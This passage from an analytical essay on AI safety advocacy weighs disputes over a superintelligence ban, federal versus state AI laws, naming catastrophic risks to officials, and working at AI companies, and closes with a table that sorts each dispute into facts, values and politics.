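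The post is weakest on what advocates should ask for. It recommends uniting behind one demand, such as an international agency for AI or a set of "red lines" that no developer may cross, and suggests that "the specific ask might matter less than the convergence". That may be true for getting onto a summit's agenda, but it can't be true of the final law, because an agency with inspectors would have different effects from a list of forbidden uses. The author partly accepts this, admitting that some regulations might do harm and asking for research that could prove the post's strategy wrong.

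It also considers the objection that early rules might lock in a bad approach, and traces the disagreement mainly to how likely people think a catastrophe is. If the chance is about 50%, the argument goes, doing nothing is much more dangerous than acting too soon. But as in Green-Lowe's calculation, a large risk increases both the value of a good law and the harm from a bad one, so someone who expects catastrophe still needs a reason to think that this law would prevent it.

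### What short timelines settle

If transformative AI is close, strategists no longer have to plan for every possible government. A 2026 essay about the assumptions behind any realistic safety strategy starts from a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2029. The essay argues that people can now ask which decisions to leave to the Trump administration and which to Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas ten years earlier they could only ask what role the state should play in general.

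The essay predicts that Xi Jinping will be governing China, one of three American companies will build the system, and trust between countries will be very low. These details help in judging interventions. A proposal to give the US government control of AI looks different once it means handing power to a particular administration, and the essay cites a conflict between the Department of War and Anthropic as a reason for caution. Two elderly leaders who hope that advanced AI will extend their lives might also be reluctant to accept a long pause.

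But the forecast supports some of these assumptions better than others. Trump's term ends in January 2029. On Kokotajlo's numbers, there is a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives after the end of 2029, when somebody else should be president. A strategy built around Trump might fit the next two years but fail in about half of the cases in the forecast.

The essay deliberately leaves other questions open, such as whether China will invade Taiwan and cut off the main supply of new chips, or whether the next Congress will block the president. It proposes a portfolio of approaches to deal with this uncertainty. Stricter transparency rules would help in many of these futures, while ways to verify a pause would be vital in some and useless in others. The essay accepts that every feasible plan carries a significant risk of extinction and argues for choosing the least bad one, but it doesn't say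 which plan that is or how much of the portfolio each approach should get. If timelines are short, we may know which government would hold a new power, but we still don't know whether it would use that power well.

### A ban on superintelligence

People who agree that AI is dangerous and that advocacy matters still have to decide what to advocate. The boldest option is to ban superintelligence. The Center for Existential Safety called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely. A reader of the post by CeSIA's head quoted this proposal from the Center's submission to the United Nations consultation.

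Safety groups' published plans contain reasons for and against such a ban. MIRI's draft treaty has much the same aim as the ban. Someone who favours the AI Futures Project's Plan A could support a ban on superintelligence but oppose one that also stopped companies from training weaker systems for safety research. A broadly drafted ban would not meet the Institute for Progress's criterion that a measure should barely slow existing AI.

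This disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether systems short of superintelligence can safely help with alignment, and partly about values. Someone who cares mostly about avoiding extinction will accept a longer delay in new medicines than someone who gives more weight to people who are ill today.

Tactics are a separate question. Green-Lowe's rule would have advocates find sponsors from both parties before endorsing a bill. If Leicht is right, a sweeping ban with sponsors only on the left could strengthen the impression that AI safety is a left-wing cause. But an ambitious bill can also make a smaller one look moderate. The post by CeSIA's head mentions a smaller bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would require developers to test their most advanced systems for loss of control before deploying them. Hawley proposed it while his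 own party's administration favored less regulation.

### State laws and a federal law

Advocates also disagree about state laws. Leicht thinks that fights over them damage credibility and achieve little, while the post by CeSIA's head includes some of them among the rules that need support now. The disagreement would matter a lot if Congress considered a law that required outside tests of powerful models but cancelled stricter state rules.

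Such a law would complicate the view that almost any safety rule is better than none. It would provide something like the second opinion Green-Lowe wanted. It could be better than having no rules but worse than the state laws it would cancel. Choosing the right comparison requires a political forecast of what Congress would do if the bill failed.

Advocates who expect Congress to pass only one major AI law for many years have reason to hold out for a stronger one. Those who expect Congress to pass nothing without a large company's support have reason to accept a weak bill and try to improve it. The two groups could agree about every clause of a bill and still choose differently. Another factual question is whether outside evaluators would be competent and independent enough to find dangerous models.

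The companies also have an interest in the law because they would have to obey it, and they often have far more access than campaigners to the officials who shape it. The post by CeSIA's head cites a count showing that, of 97 meetings senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. A company might prefer rules it can easily follow, or one national law instead of many state ones. It also knows more than most legislators about how to test a model. Its interest is a good reason to check its proposals closely, but doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

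### Whether to name the danger

Another dispute involved CeSIA itself. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for red lines in AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. The final text named no specific risk. Its supporters wanted it to help them gain access to officials, and feared that officials would dismiss all of it if it mentioned a danger those officials didn't believe in. CeSIA had pressed the others to name the risks. It declined to sign and sent its own submission.

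In the post, CeSIA's head describes the people in the other groups as thoughtful and their bet as defensible. They too took catastrophic risk seriously, but they disagreed with CeSIA about how officials would react. Institutional interest also plays a part, because a group that sounds like a campaigner may stop being invited to official meetings. CeSIA felt this pressure and removed the page about risks from its website, which its head now considers a mistake.

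### Working at the companies

In 2021 Muehlhauser suggested that people interested in strategy spend time at a leading AI company. Advocates disagree about how much good safety-minded staff can do at these companies. Transformer reports that safety-minded researchers have persuaded companies to devote significant computing power to alignment research.

In a post, CeSIA's head treats employees as an unusually valuable audience. Chief executives can get meetings with heads of state, and employees can press them to speak more frankly about the danger. Employees can also sign public statements and object when a company weakens a safety promise. The post also mentions resigning in public, but each person can do that only once, and if everyone who cares about safety leaves, nobody remains to object.

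Critics of the companies doubt that this influence outweighs the drawbacks. Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US told Transformer that some people in AI safety still divide the companies into good and bad ones, although all of them are in the same dangerous race. Others worry that a respected safety team makes a company look more careful than it is.

To decide whether to stay, an employee who is concerned about the long-term danger therefore also needs to judge how dangerous the present work is and how much they can change.

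| Dispute | Facts | Values | Political judgement | Institutional interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Can weaker systems safely help to solve alignment? | How long a delay in AI's benefits is a lower risk of extinction worth? | Would a sweeping bill help a narrower one or discredit it? | AI companies would lose a main line of research |
| Federal law that overrides state laws | Would outside evaluators find dangerous models? | How sure should a government be before it blocks a product? | Would Congress pass something stronger if this failed? | Companies may prefer a single set of rules that they can easily follow |
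| Naming the danger in public | How many officials have already considered the risk? | How frank should advocates be about what they fear? | Would officials listen or stop reading? | Groups want to keep their invitations |
| Leaving AI companies | How much do safety staff change from inside? | Is it acceptable to help build something that might kill everyone in order to make it safer? | Do resignations influence lawmakers more than internal dissent does? | Companies want to keep staff, and staff may want to keep their pay |

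Technical research could help with the first two questions about facts, and interviews with officials and former employees might help with the others. Research can't settle the questions about values, though it can show people what they would give up with each choice. The political judgements are hard because each depends on what would happen if advocates acted differently, and advocates see only one result from each campaign.

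More advocates would not have removed the need to choose. In each dispute, people who already believed that AI was dangerous had reasons to take opposite sides, and an advocate lobbying Congress would still have needed to know whether to give up state laws for a federal one. The task was fairly clear for audits, whistleblower protection and explaining to legislators what a data centre is, and there a shortage of advocates was probably the larger problem.
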